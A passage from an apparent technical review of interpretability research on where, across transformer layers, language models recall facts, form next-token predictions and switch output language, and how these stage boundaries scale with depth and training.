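The order is the same in all six models, but neither matching rule fits all three pairs. Between the two Llama 3 models, the same-fraction rule predicts that the second name will move from layer 13.5 to 33.8, which is close to the measured 30.7. Between the two Llama 2 models, it predicts layer 20.3, but the name barely moves from layer 16, as the same-index rule predicts. The Pythia pair also fits the same-index rule better. The Llama 3 comparison is more informative because the gap in layer count is much larger. These averages exclude cases where Patchscopes never found the name, which were roughly half of the Lennon cases in most of the Llama models.

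A fixed order of stages could make a model fail such questions even when it has stored both facts. Each token passes through the layers once, from bottom to top. Suppose only the first 12 of 32 layers can enrich a subject. They can get from "Imagine" to Lennon, but Lennon's name reaches the final token around the middle of the stack, after the layers that could add facts about him have run. The model can then output his wife's name only if some later layer also stores that fact. Giving every stage more layers wouldn't help, because the enrichment layers would still run before the name arrives. Writing out "John Lennon" as an intermediate step does help, because the name then enters at the bottom as new input.

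Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with back-patching, which means copying an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and letting the model continue, so that the same information passes through some layers twice. They tried this on questions that a model got wrong although it could answer each half separately. For 32 to 66% of these questions, depending on the model and the token, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer, so earlier layers can evidently often supply what later ones lack. The test is lenient, though, because a 32-layer model offers 496 pairs of layers to try and one success is enough. If lateness causes the failures, Lennon's name should also appear later when a model gets the question wrong. It did in four of the six models, but not in Llama 2 13B or Pythia 6.9B.

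Late recall can't be the only problem, because models evidently struggle to combine two steps even when they have nothing to recall. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested two-step questions whose facts were all in the prompt: three people's birth years, and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. No model reliably beat the guessing rate of 33.3%, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were present.

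The steps may also occur out of order in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps. On two-step questions, the answers emerged in the expected order. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same order with the logit lens, with the transition between the two steps at layer 5 in the model it studied. But on four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that the final answer was readable at the final token from layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer was readable at the subject, at layer 5.6.

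Liu and colleagues infer that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention selects among them. That would fit enrichment better than a strict sequence of steps. However, they kept every question for which a model answered both the question and all its parts correctly, which doesn't rule out shortcuts from the subject straight to the final answer.

The measured depth also depends on the choice of questions. The two Patchscopes studies both tested Llama 3 8B on two-step questions with the same set-up. Biran and colleagues found the intermediate answer at layer 8.9 and the final one at layer 13.5, while Liu and colleagues found them at layers 4.6 and 10.1. Both answers shifted by more than 0.1 in relative depth with the same model and method.

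### Newer families and mixture-of-experts models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. These came from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, along with versions of Llama and Qwen trained on output from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The early site at the subject's last token appeared in every family, but in Qwen, early attention had an unusually large effect. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this effect was concentrated in the fourth of 28 layers (relative depth 0.14).

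Choe and colleagues' evidence that attention supplies the facts in Qwen is mixed. Disabling the most important MLP layer removed 84% of the tracing effect, while disabling the most important attention layer removed only 8%. However, when they switched off five early attention sublayers together, the model produced far fewer words related to the subject. They trust the second test more because information can get around a single blocked attention layer. But early attention also joins the pieces of a name, so switching it off could prevent recall even if the MLPs supply the fact.

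In mixture-of-experts models, each token goes to only a few of a layer's MLPs, called experts. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) added noise to the subject, as Meng and colleagues had, but restored the experts' combined output at the final token. Restoring it worked best at layer 44 of 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B (a relative depth of 0.92) and layer 19 of 32 in Mixtral 8x7B (0.59). Mixtral's peak was broad, and layer 21 did slightly better on a second set of facts, but that is still much shallower than Qwen's best layer. Lu and colleagues selected the facts separately for each model, which may account for some of the difference. A single expert accounted for about half of the effect at Qwen's layer 44, while no single expert stood out in Mixtral.

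A different measurement gives much more regular results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how much each layer's MLP or experts raise the answer's log-probability when the output head is applied directly (*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*). The increase peaked on average at layer 13.5 of 16 in OLMoE, 20.4 of 24 in Qwen 1.5-MoE and 26.7 of 32 in Mixtral. These relative depths of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.83 are nearly equal, as the same-fraction rule predicts. Among models without separate experts, Mistral 7B peaked at 0.83 and Llama 7B at 0.78.

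Li and colleagues report a peak at 90.2% of depth for the ordinary Qwen 1.5 7B and take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models process knowledge earlier. But they also place that peak at layer 27.08 of 32, which is 84.6% of depth, so the contrast with Qwen 1.5-MoE disappears.

This regularity probably has more to do with forming the next token than with recalling the fact, because the measure only detects a contribution once the output head can decode it. For Mixtral, the measure gives 0.83, while Lu and colleagues' restoration experiment gives 0.59.

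The depth at which an answer appears also depends on its length. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that one-token answers first appeared at layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B (relative depth 0.47) and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B (0.63). For answers with several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token did not appear until around layer 25 in both models (0.78). Later tokens of the same answer appeared at earlier layers.

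The replications support a shared order of events better than shared relative depths. Information about the subject usually becomes available in the lower layers, before the answer appears at the final token, although four-step questions are a possible exception. The relative depth of each event varies between models even when the method is the same. The most consistent relative depths come from a measure close to the output, and it is unclear whether they reflect recall at all.

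| Model | Method | Event located | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Causal tracing, one activation | Subject's vector carries the fact | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 XL | Causal tracing, ten MLPs | MLPs enrich the subject | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | Causal tracing, ten attention sublayers | Attention brings the answer to the final token | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 XL | Inspecting attention weights | Heads map subjects to attributes | 0.50–0.94 |
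| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Causal tracing, attention | Attention acts at the subject | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Freezing the subject's activation | Subject needs no further processing | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 8B | Freezing the subject's activation | Subject needs no further processing | 0.22 |
| Six Llama and Pythia models | Patchscopes, two-step questions | Intermediate answer readable at the subject | 0.14–0.34 |
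| Six Llama and Pythia models | Patchscopes, two-step questions | Final answer readable at the final token | 0.38–0.51 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Tuned lens | One-token answer surfaces | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | Tuned lens | One-token answer surfaces | 0.63 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Restoring experts' output | Experts support the answer at the final token | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Restoring experts' output | Experts support the answer at the final token | 0.92 |
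| Mixtral 8x7B | Gain in log-probability | Experts promote the answer most strongly | 0.83 |
| OLMoE | Gain in log-probability | Experts promote the answer most strongly | 0.85 |

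## Where the next token takes shape

A model must turn a recalled fact into a next-token prediction before it can output it. Researchers usually use the logit lens to see when this happens. Csordás and colleagues applied it to all 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B and compared each layer's prediction with the final one, measuring the KL divergence between them and how many of their top five tokens matched. Neither measure improved much in the first half of the model. Near the middle, the divergence began to fall and the overlap rose steeply.

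Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, found a similar curve in Llama 2 70B, which also has 80 layers. They tracked entropy, which measures how widely the lens spreads its probability. Entropy was about 14 bits up to layer 40, equivalent to a random choice among about 16,000 of the model's 32,000 tokens. From layer 41 to layer 70 it was 1 or 2 bits, equivalent to a random choice among two to four tokens.

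The early layers can still be doing useful computation in the flat first half. Wendler and colleagues also measured how closely the residual stream aligns with the directions that the output head reads. On a scale where a typical token's own output vector scores 100%, the stream scored around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30%. Most of its content therefore lies in directions that barely affect the lens, though later layers can still use it.

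The flat stretch largely disappears with the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues found that its predictions tend to improve smoothly from layer to layer. Because the tuned lens can do some of the later layers' computation itself, its curve may rise too early. The steep part of the logit-lens curve is best read as the point where the prediction takes a form the output head can use, after earlier layers have done much of the preparation.

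### The two halves of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues also looked for a change near the middle without using the output head. They began with the size of what each layer adds, compared with the stream h that it adds to:

relative contribution = length of (attention output + MLP output) / length of h

This ratio was fairly steady through the first half and dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers.

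Some decline is expected as the stream grows, because the usual training penalty on large weights discourages later layers from producing proportionally larger outputs. But growth alone should cause only a gradual decline. In the earlier example, where each layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, the ratio after l layers is 1/√l. It falls only from 0.17 at layer 35 to 0.15 at layer 45, so the sharp drop needs another explanation.

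Next they measured the cosine similarity between what a layer adds and the stream. Suppose the stream is (10, 0). Adding (0, 2) writes something new, and the cosine is 0. Adding (−2, 0) partly erases what is there, with a cosine of −1, while adding (2, 0) strengthens it, with a cosine of 1. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was close to 0 at the first layer, mostly positive for a stretch after that, and largely negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle, at about the depth where the contributions shrink, it abruptly turned positive. On this reading, the model stops erasing information and starts strengthening what it has.

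Csordás and colleagues point out two weaknesses in that reading. First, a layer can erase and write at once. Adding (−2, 5) gives a cosine of −0.37, which looks like mild erasing although most of the addition is new. Second, models seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and a new one need not be perpendicular to the old ones.

Their third experiment was causal. They ran a prompt normally, ran it again with one layer skipped, and measured how much each later layer's addition changed:

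change = length of (normal addition − addition after the skip) / length of normal addition

The effect of skipping a layer was taken as the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so that a layer that matters only occasionally would still show up. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, but changed the model's output about as much as skipping one in the first half. So the late layers matter to the prediction but depend little on one another's results.

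In a second version, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. The architecture accounts for part of this. In an 80-layer model, attention can carry the output of layer 10 to later tokens in any of the 70 layers above it, but the output of layer 70 in only 10. But this difference would again produce a steady decline rather than a drop near the middle.

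The contributions shrink, change direction and have less influence on later tokens at about the same depth, where the logit lens output also starts to approach the final prediction. Any one of these changes might be an artifact of how it is measured, but a real change in processing is more likely when they all occur together. The prediction neurons that Lad and colleagues counted also begin to appear around the middle.

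The four measures aren't independent, though. A layer that adds little barely changes the input to later layers, so those layers will tend to behave as they would without it. If all the remaining layers add little, the logit lens prediction will tend to be close to the final answer, because the lens leaves out only those layers' additions. The cosine result overlaps least with the others because it ignores length.

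Most of these results are also based on ten GSM8K problems. Csordás and colleagues chose mathematics because missing layers hurt performance on it most. Ten problems contain enough tokens to give a clear curve for that kind of text, but they provide little evidence about dialogue or code, and a layer with no effect on these ten prompts may affect others.

The contrast between the halves also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, and in the instruction-tuned 70B model. It was weaker in Qwen 3. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, later layers kept contributing at a more stable rate. The 32-billion-parameter model was a clear exception. Its early layers hardly built on one another's results from earlier tokens, and it began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64. Its late layers contributed more than its early ones but still had little effect on later tokens. The published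 version of the study by Csordás and colleagues adds the OLMo 2 family. The evidence for a boundary near the midpoint is strong for Llama 3.1 working through arithmetic, but Qwen 3 32B is a large transformer without one.

### Guesses before the midpoint

Gupta and colleagues argue that the first half of a model already contains predictions worth reading, rather than only preparing for later ones. They call the process "guess-then-refine". Their evidence is that in the earliest layers of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens mostly shows one of the ten most common tokens, whereas only about a third of the model's final predictions are among those ten. The model later replaces most of these guesses, and nearly all of its early guesses of rarer tokens.

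According to this account, early layers sensibly rely on token frequency until they have gathered more context. The ten most common tokens make up roughly a quarter of English Wikipedia, so the best guess without any context is one of them.

However, the guesses appear only with the tuned lens, not the logit lens. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to the logit lens's known failure at that depth. They also found that the average probability the tuned lens gives to common tokens matches that of the model's final layer, while the logit lens gives them far too little.

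That match is weak evidence, because the tuned lens is trained to match the final layer. If an early activation contained nothing useful about the next token, the lens would match best by ignoring it and using the constant vector b to reproduce each token's overall frequency. "The" would then rank first almost every time, whether or not the model was predicting anything.

Their other check, retraining the lens with much less weight on "the", is harder to dismiss, because such a lens should have ranked the word far lower than it did. But the check covers only one word. Showing that the guess comes from the model rather than the lens would require removing it from the early layers and seeing whether later layers behave differently. Until then, the safer conclusion is that a linear map can recover little information about the context from the earliest layers.

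The evidence for early narrowing is stronger when the prompt limits the possible answers. On multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found that the letters A to D reach the top ranks within the first half of the model. Their order then keeps changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On sentiment questions, Pythia-6.9B on average ranks "positive" first until the last layer, whatever its final answer. Their experiment that patches between the two kinds of question also supports two steps, narrowing the options and then choosing among them, and it doesn't rely on a lens.

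This also makes the curves from Llama 3.1 70B harder to interpret. Once the letters A to D are the model's four most likely tokens, its top five share at least four tokens with the final top five, even if it does not yet favor one of the letters. Overlap can therefore rise when the model has settled on the kind of answer to give but not on the answer itself.

### The shift to the output language

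Translation separates choosing a meaning from choosing a word, because the same meaning has a different word in each language. Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word to translate, such as "fleur". They picked words whose Chinese and English translations are each a single token, so the logit lens could give the probability of each translation directly.

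In all three Llama 2 models, with 32, 40 and 80 layers, neither the Chinese word for "flower" nor the English word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle. The Chinese word overtook it near the end, spiking in the last five layers.

This sequence starts at about the same relative depth in all three model sizes, but it seems to end a fixed number of layers before the output, as in the mixed case, where a deeper model lengthens only the middle of the stack. The evidence for a fixed end is rough, since Chinese is already ahead from layer 71 in the 80-layer model.

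Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama 2 works with concepts in its middle layers, rather than translating into English and then into Chinese, because most of the stream in those layers points away from the output vectors of any language. They suggest that these concepts lie closer to English words because English made up 89.7% of the model's training data. They avoided the tuned lens for this experiment because its training would teach it to turn an internal "flower" straight into the Chinese word, which would hide the intermediate English word they were looking for.

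The finding that the output language appears late has held up better than the finding that models first pass through English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, repeated the test on Llama 2 7B and two more multilingual models, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B. In all three, the target language became most visible in the later layers. English competed with it strongly in Llama 2, less in Aya and least in Apertus, where the target language also rose earlier. The late signal was sharper when the model copied a word than when it had to find the word itself to fill a gap in a sentence.

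They then compared three ways of identifying the language in a model's intermediate activations, using exam questions in ten languages other than English. The logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the tuned lens did. The third method, which sorts activations into one cluster per language without using the output head, also favoured the language of the question. Between 50 and 75% of the way through Llama 3.1's layers, the logit lens still assigned considerable probability to English, while the clusters already matched the question's language.

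Bayazit and colleagues fitted the clusters to activations labelled by input language, so the clusters may only detect the prompt's language and aren't a neutral way to judge between the methods. They don't claim to know which method is right. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026), whose full title includes the answer "Everywhere", disputes the common view that these features sit mainly in the first and last layers.

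Patching doesn't require choosing a lens. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in the other. They copied the last token's activation from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. When the good run was a translation into English, patching at a middle layer made the model switch to English. In Gemma 3 4B, the switch worked equally well when the activation came from a different sentence or was averaged over many sentences, so at that depth the patch supplied a language but no particular content.

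One layer later, the activation from the matching sentence began to outperform the others, which means it now carried content as well. The change appeared at the same layer in a reading-comprehension test. In Gemma, copying the activation from the same question in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying activations from other questions never raised accuracy much above the 25% expected from guessing.

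| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Switch to another target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 (0.47) | 17 (0.50) | 24 (0.71) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 (0.56) | 19 (0.59) | 28 (0.88) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 (0.41) | 14 (0.44) | 24 (0.75) |

The events happen in the same order in all three models. But they happen four or five layers later in Qwen3.5 9B than in Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same number of layers, so no matching rule based on layer count can account for the difference.

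The last column is the least certain. Qian and Scherrer based it on pairs of closely related languages, Norwegian Nynorsk with Swedish and Ukrainian with Russian, and in Gemma the patch switched the language of at most 12% of these translations. The patch worked more often when the languages were further apart, reaching 44% for Khmer and Chinese, and most of the switches away from English still began at layers 22 to 24. In Llama, the switch to English also built up gradually over layers 10 to 13, so listing a single layer makes it look more abrupt than it was.

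### Late for some tokens

All the curves so far average over many tokens. Gupta and colleagues separated them by type, using the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the eventual prediction reaches first place. These are their figures for Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers:

| Token the model goes on to predict | First in first place, on average | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | About layer 5 | 0.16 |
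| Noun, verb or adjective | About layer 20 | 0.63 |
| One-token fact | Layer 15 | 0.47 |
| Three-token fact, first token | Layer 27 | 0.84 |
| Three-token fact, second token | Layer 20 | 0.63 |
| Three-token fact, third token | Layer 12 | 0.38 |

In Llama 3 8B, the figure for determiners was about the same as the figure for nouns, verbs and adjectives. The figure for determiners is probably too low, because early guesses of "the" are sometimes right by chance. But lucky guesses can't explain the results for factual answers, where the third token of a name appears 15 layers earlier than the first even though it is no more common. This is presumably because the first two tokens nearly determine the third. When the model gave a wrong answer, later tokens still tended to appear earlier, but the first token of a multi-token name no longer appeared later than a one-token answer.

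A different kind of model shows some of the same pattern. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) studies transformers that run the same layers repeatedly and can stop at a different depth for each token. On web text, spaces stopped earliest, after 3.58 passes on average, and words latest, after 4.25. Numerals stopped before words on web text but after them on simple children's stories. The paper attributes this difference to the easy, recurring arithmetic in the stories, where extra computation helps, although the two experiments also differed in scale.

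Under a stricter definition, most tokens settle late in five of the six models tested. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) used the logit lens to find the layer after which the top token never changes again. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers was 85% in gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 33% in Llama 3.1 8B, and over half in the other four models. One of those four was the same Llama model after further training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so two models with the same architecture can fall on opposite sides of 50%.

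The text may explain part of that difference, because each model was continuing its own output from only nine prompts. In one run of 2,048 tokens, the original Llama got stuck in a loop and used 45 different tokens, while the retrained version used 311. Repeated text is easy to predict. But gpt-oss-20B was the most repetitive of the six models on one prompt and still had the largest share of late-settling tokens. Hu also found that the probability narrows to a few candidates around the middle of the stack, before the top candidate is fixed. This fits both the midpoint change in Llama 3.1 70B and the early narrowing on multiple-choice questions.

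A token's difficulty seems to be only weakly related to how late the model settles on a prediction. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (a 2025 study using the tuned lens) measured the correlation between wrong answers and later commitment to an answer. Nearly all the correlations were positive, but 80% were below 0.3. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) nevertheless measures reasoning effort by the proportion of tokens in a response whose predictions settle in late layers.

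Within Pythia-6.9B, the prediction appears at depths from 0.16 to 0.84, depending on the type of token. This range is much wider than the gap between the three models in the patching experiment at any one step. Output formation can fairly be called late for nouns, verbs and the first token of a long name. For function words and the ends of names, a usable prediction is often available in the first half of the network, even if the top token changes again before the output.

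The mix of function words and content words in the test text affects any comparison between models. Suppose function words become the top prediction at layer 5 of 32 and content words at layer 20. If the text has equal numbers of each, the average is layer 12.5, or 0.39 of the model's depth. If only 30% are function words, the average is layer 15.5, or 0.48. Two identical models tested on different text could therefore appear to differ by about a tenth of their depth.

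## Whether stage boundaries keep their place as models grow

Comparing models of different sizes from one family, on the same text and with the same measure, avoids several of the problems described so far. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compared Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters in this way. They measured effective depth, the depth at which a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. They conclude that this boundary moves to higher layers in larger models but stays at about the same relative depth. Their figures support this for one definition of the boundary but are less clear for the other two.

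### Qwen 2.5 at four sizes

At each size, Hu and colleagues tested a base model, an instruction-tuned model, and a version of the base model trained further on output from DeepSeek-R1. They used text from HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics contest much harder than GSM8K.

Their first definition places the boundary where the cosine similarity between a layer's addition and the residual stream turns from negative to positive, as it did near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. The other two use the logit lens. One places the boundary at the layer where the KL divergence from the final prediction drops below half its maximum, and the other at the first layer whose top five tokens overlap with the final top five by more than 30%.

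These are the results for the instruction-tuned models on HellaSwag. Layer numbers start from 0, so layer 16 of 28 has a relative depth of 17/28, or 0.61.

| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | KL divergence halves | Top-five overlap passes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 16 (0.61) | 21 (0.79) | 23 (0.86) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 17 (0.64) | 25 (0.93) | 26 (0.96) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27 (0.58) | 40 (0.85) | 45 (0.96) |
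| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43 (0.69) | 60 (0.95) | 61 (0.97) |

The same-fraction rule best fits the number of layers that remain after the boundary. By the cosine measure, 11 and 10 layers remain in the two 28-layer models, and 20 remain in both the 48-layer and 64-layer models. Starting from the 28-layer average of 10.5, the same-fraction rule predicts 18 layers in the 48-layer model and 24 in the 64-layer one. The same-distance rule predicts 10.5 in both, and the same-index rule predicts 30.5 and 46.5. The same-fraction rule is still imperfect, since the count doesn't rise between 48 and 64 layers. It fits better on GSM8K, where 7, 7, 15 and 17 layers remain and it predicts 12 and 16 for the two larger models.

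By top-five overlap, only 4, 1, 2 and 2 layers remain after the boundary, which is closer to a fixed distance from the output. A fixed distance would also explain why Hu and colleagues found the logit-lens boundaries at slightly higher fractions in larger models. If two layers always remain, the boundary's relative depth in an L-layer model is 1 − 2/L, which rises from 0.93 at 28 layers to 0.97 at 64. But the evidence is thin. For the 64-layer model, a fixed fraction predicts about six remaining layers and a fixed distance predicts two or three, a gap about as small as the three-layer difference between the two 28-layer models. By the KL measure, 6, 2, 7 and 3 layers remain, which fits neither rule well.

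The cosine and overlap results together suggest the mixed case, in which the middle of the stack gains layers as models grow but the final stage stays a few layers long. Llama 2's late switch to Chinese also suggested this.

The boundaries described as "stable" still vary a fair amount. Excluding one outlier, the cosine boundary ranges from 0.56 to 0.75 across the twelve models and three datasets, a span of 12 layers in the largest model. The outlier is the 7B base model on GSM8K, at 0.43, compared with 0.61 on the other two datasets. The KL measure has a stranger outlier, the 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, which scores 0.07 on GSM8K, compared with 0.75 on HellaSwag and 0.89 on AIME. It seems unlikely that this model finishes building features by its second layer only on GSM8K's primary-school word problems. The low value more likely results from how the boundary is defined,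 since a brief spike at the first layer would raise the maximum and let the curve fall below half of it almost immediately. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

The study also covers a single model family with only three distinct layer counts. Its 1.5B and 7B "base" models are specialised in mathematics, while the larger ones are general, so differences between base models of different sizes may come from their training as well as their size.

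Although the boundary between building and refining is stable in this family, other features can move as the models grow. According to *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), the layer where a probe best distinguishes tests from real use is 96% of the way up Qwen 2.5 1.5B but 3% of the way up the 32B model.

### Harder problems and reasoning models

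If a model used more layers for harder problems, its boundary would depend on the prompt, and no single relative depth would describe it well. Csordás and colleagues tested for this with a depth score, which builds on their experiment of skipping a layer for only the first part of a text. If e is the average change that skipping layer l causes in what higher layers add at later tokens, then

depth score = sum of (l × e) / sum of e

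This is the same kind of average as the centre of gravity in the BERT studies. If four layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If the effects are in the reverse order, it is 3.

In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models tested, the score didn't rise with difficulty in MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, or with the number of steps in MQuAKE, where a question chains several facts together. The tests used 20 problems at each MATH difficulty level and 20 MQuAKE questions for each number of steps.

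They also tested individual prompts by replacing one token's activation at one layer with an average activation, which erases the token's information at that layer. If a model solved an arithmetic problem step by step in successive groups of layers, the numbers needed for the last step should matter until a later layer than the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers stopped mattering at about the same point, near the middle of the stack. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but the numbers needed for later steps still didn't matter until a later layer than the others.

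Hu and colleagues' comparison of datasets is consistent with this. In the instruction-tuned 32B model, the cosine boundary is at layer 43 for both HellaSwag and AIME, and the KL boundary is two layers earlier for AIME, the harder dataset, than for HellaSwag.

Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to move the boundary up either. On AIME, the 32B base model's three boundaries are at layers 46, 59 and 60. After training on DeepSeek-R1's output, they are at 46, 57 and 58. Hu and colleagues infer that such models reason better because they write out more steps, not because they do more within each token. That inference is reasonable, but these models started from the base model's weights, so the comparison can't show what a model trained to reason from the beginning would do.

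A more controlled experiment did find some effect of difficulty. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* tested models on family stories in which they have to combine between 2 and 10 relationships to work out another, such as "grandson". The answer is always a single token, so the model can't spread the work over several tokens. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens began to show the right answer several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no difference, but they were also bad at the task at every story length.

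The paper suggests that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. This seems right, since even the solution to a contest problem is mostly easy tokens. The depth score has a similar weakness because it combines effects at many positions in the answer.

Patching showed that in longer stories, information about a relationship tended to leave its own token at an earlier layer. A hard problem can therefore make one step start earlier and another finish later, so the average of the two layers might not change.

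### How training moves the boundary

The pretrained models' fixed use of depth might come from the transformer design or from what they learned to predict. To separate these explanations, Csordás and colleagues trained small standard transformers and small MoEUT models from scratch on arithmetic. MoEUT is a mixture-of-experts design that shares weights between layers, so an operation learned for an early layer is also available in later ones. They trained each design twice, once to predict both the question and the answer and once to predict only the answer.

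All the models trained from scratch used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation, unlike the pretrained models. But when training also included predicting the question, the standard transformer made little use of its second half, while MoEUT still used its later layers. Training on answers alone also improved accuracy on problems longer than those in training. On one set of longer problems, accuracy rose from 36% to 63% for MoEUT and from 41% to 48% for the standard transformer.

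Csordás and colleagues suggest that a model has to use capacity on the many ways an unpredictable question might continue, which leaves fewer layers for working out the answer. If so, the boundary near the midpoint comes partly from the training objective. But they inspected only four examples by hand, and findings from a model that only does arithmetic may not apply well to one that predicts web text.

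Fine-tuning a pretrained model on the same kind of arithmetic changed little. In Llama 3.2 3B, later layers seemed to become more important when Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect over 20 problems, but in individual problems the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer. Fine-tuning had a larger effect in the family-story experiments when it was drastic enough. Retraining every weight of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories made relationships readable at much earlier layers and made hard answers appear at later layers than easy ones, but it also destroyed the models' general ability to predict text. A lighter method, which adjusted only the attention sublayers, preserved that ability and did not change the layers at which relationships became readable.

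Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, moved the boundary without any such loss. They trained one 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters in the usual way. They started others with a few layers and repeatedly duplicated layers in the middle during training until there were 24. All the final models had the same architecture and nearly the same loss on unseen text.

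They then used the tuned lens to read an answer from every layer on simple problems, such as finding c when a = 3, b = 8 and c = a. The conventionally trained model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models also scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher on mathematical word problems. All these models have 24 layers, so the difference in depth cannot come from the rule used to match layers between models.

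### Why stages might stretch

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three accounts of what extra layers do. These may help explain why the boundary keeps roughly the same relative depth within a conventionally trained family, if it does.

A deeper model could use its extra layers in three ways. First, it might compose new steps, with its early layers doing the same work as those of a shallower model and the extra layers building more abstract features on top. This would favour the same-index rule, in which stage boundaries stay at the same layer number. Second, the layers might approximate a smooth process, which a deeper model follows in smaller steps. Third, many layers might attempt the same job with different errors that partly cancel. In either of the last two cases, stages could stretch across more layers as the model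 gets deeper.

To test the first account, Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream in Pythia models of different depths. In the middle layers, the average angle shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. We would expect this if deeper models make finer adjustments, and it counts against the idea that they add new steps. The growth of the stream explains only part of the decrease. In the earlier example, where every layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, quadrupling the number of layers roughly halves the average angle, whereas inverse proportion would quarter it. The first and last layers made similarly large turns in models of every depth, which again fits the mixed case.

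They also estimated how depth affects loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. They assumed that width, depth and the amount of training data each contribute a separate term:

loss = a / width^α + b / depth^β + c / data^γ + constant

About 200 data points from Chinchilla, a set of models DeepMind trained to study scaling, give an estimate of 1.2 ± 0.3 for β. If β is 1, doubling the depth halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

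The second and third accounts predict different values of β. Under averaging, each of L layers supplies 1/L of the result, with an error of about 1/L. Independent errors accumulate like a random walk, so the total error is about

√L × 1/L = 1/√L

Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of this error, so it falls as 1/L. In a smooth process, each layer's error comes from replacing a short piece of curve with a straight step, and is about 1/L². The total is then

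√L × 1/L² = 1/L^1.5

and the loss falls as 1/L³. Doubling the depth would cut it to an eighth.

Liu and colleagues checked both predictions by training small networks to imitate a 128-layer one. The exponent was about 1 when the 128 layers had independent weights, but it approached 3 by the end of training when they shared the same weights, which makes the process smooth.

Before training had converged, however, the smooth process also gave an exponent of about 1. Convergence was especially slow when the target predictions were sharply peaked, as next-token predictions often are. So an exponent near 1 doesn't by itself rule out a smooth process in language models. Liu and colleagues also argue that neighbouring layers change the residual stream in largely unrelated directions, whereas steps along a smooth path should point in similar directions. They favour averaging on these grounds but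 accept that another mechanism could produce the same pattern.

Averaging alone can't explain the stages, because there would be none if every layer did the same job. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that layers form groups, each with its own job, and that averaging happens within each group. Extra layers would then enlarge every group in proportion.

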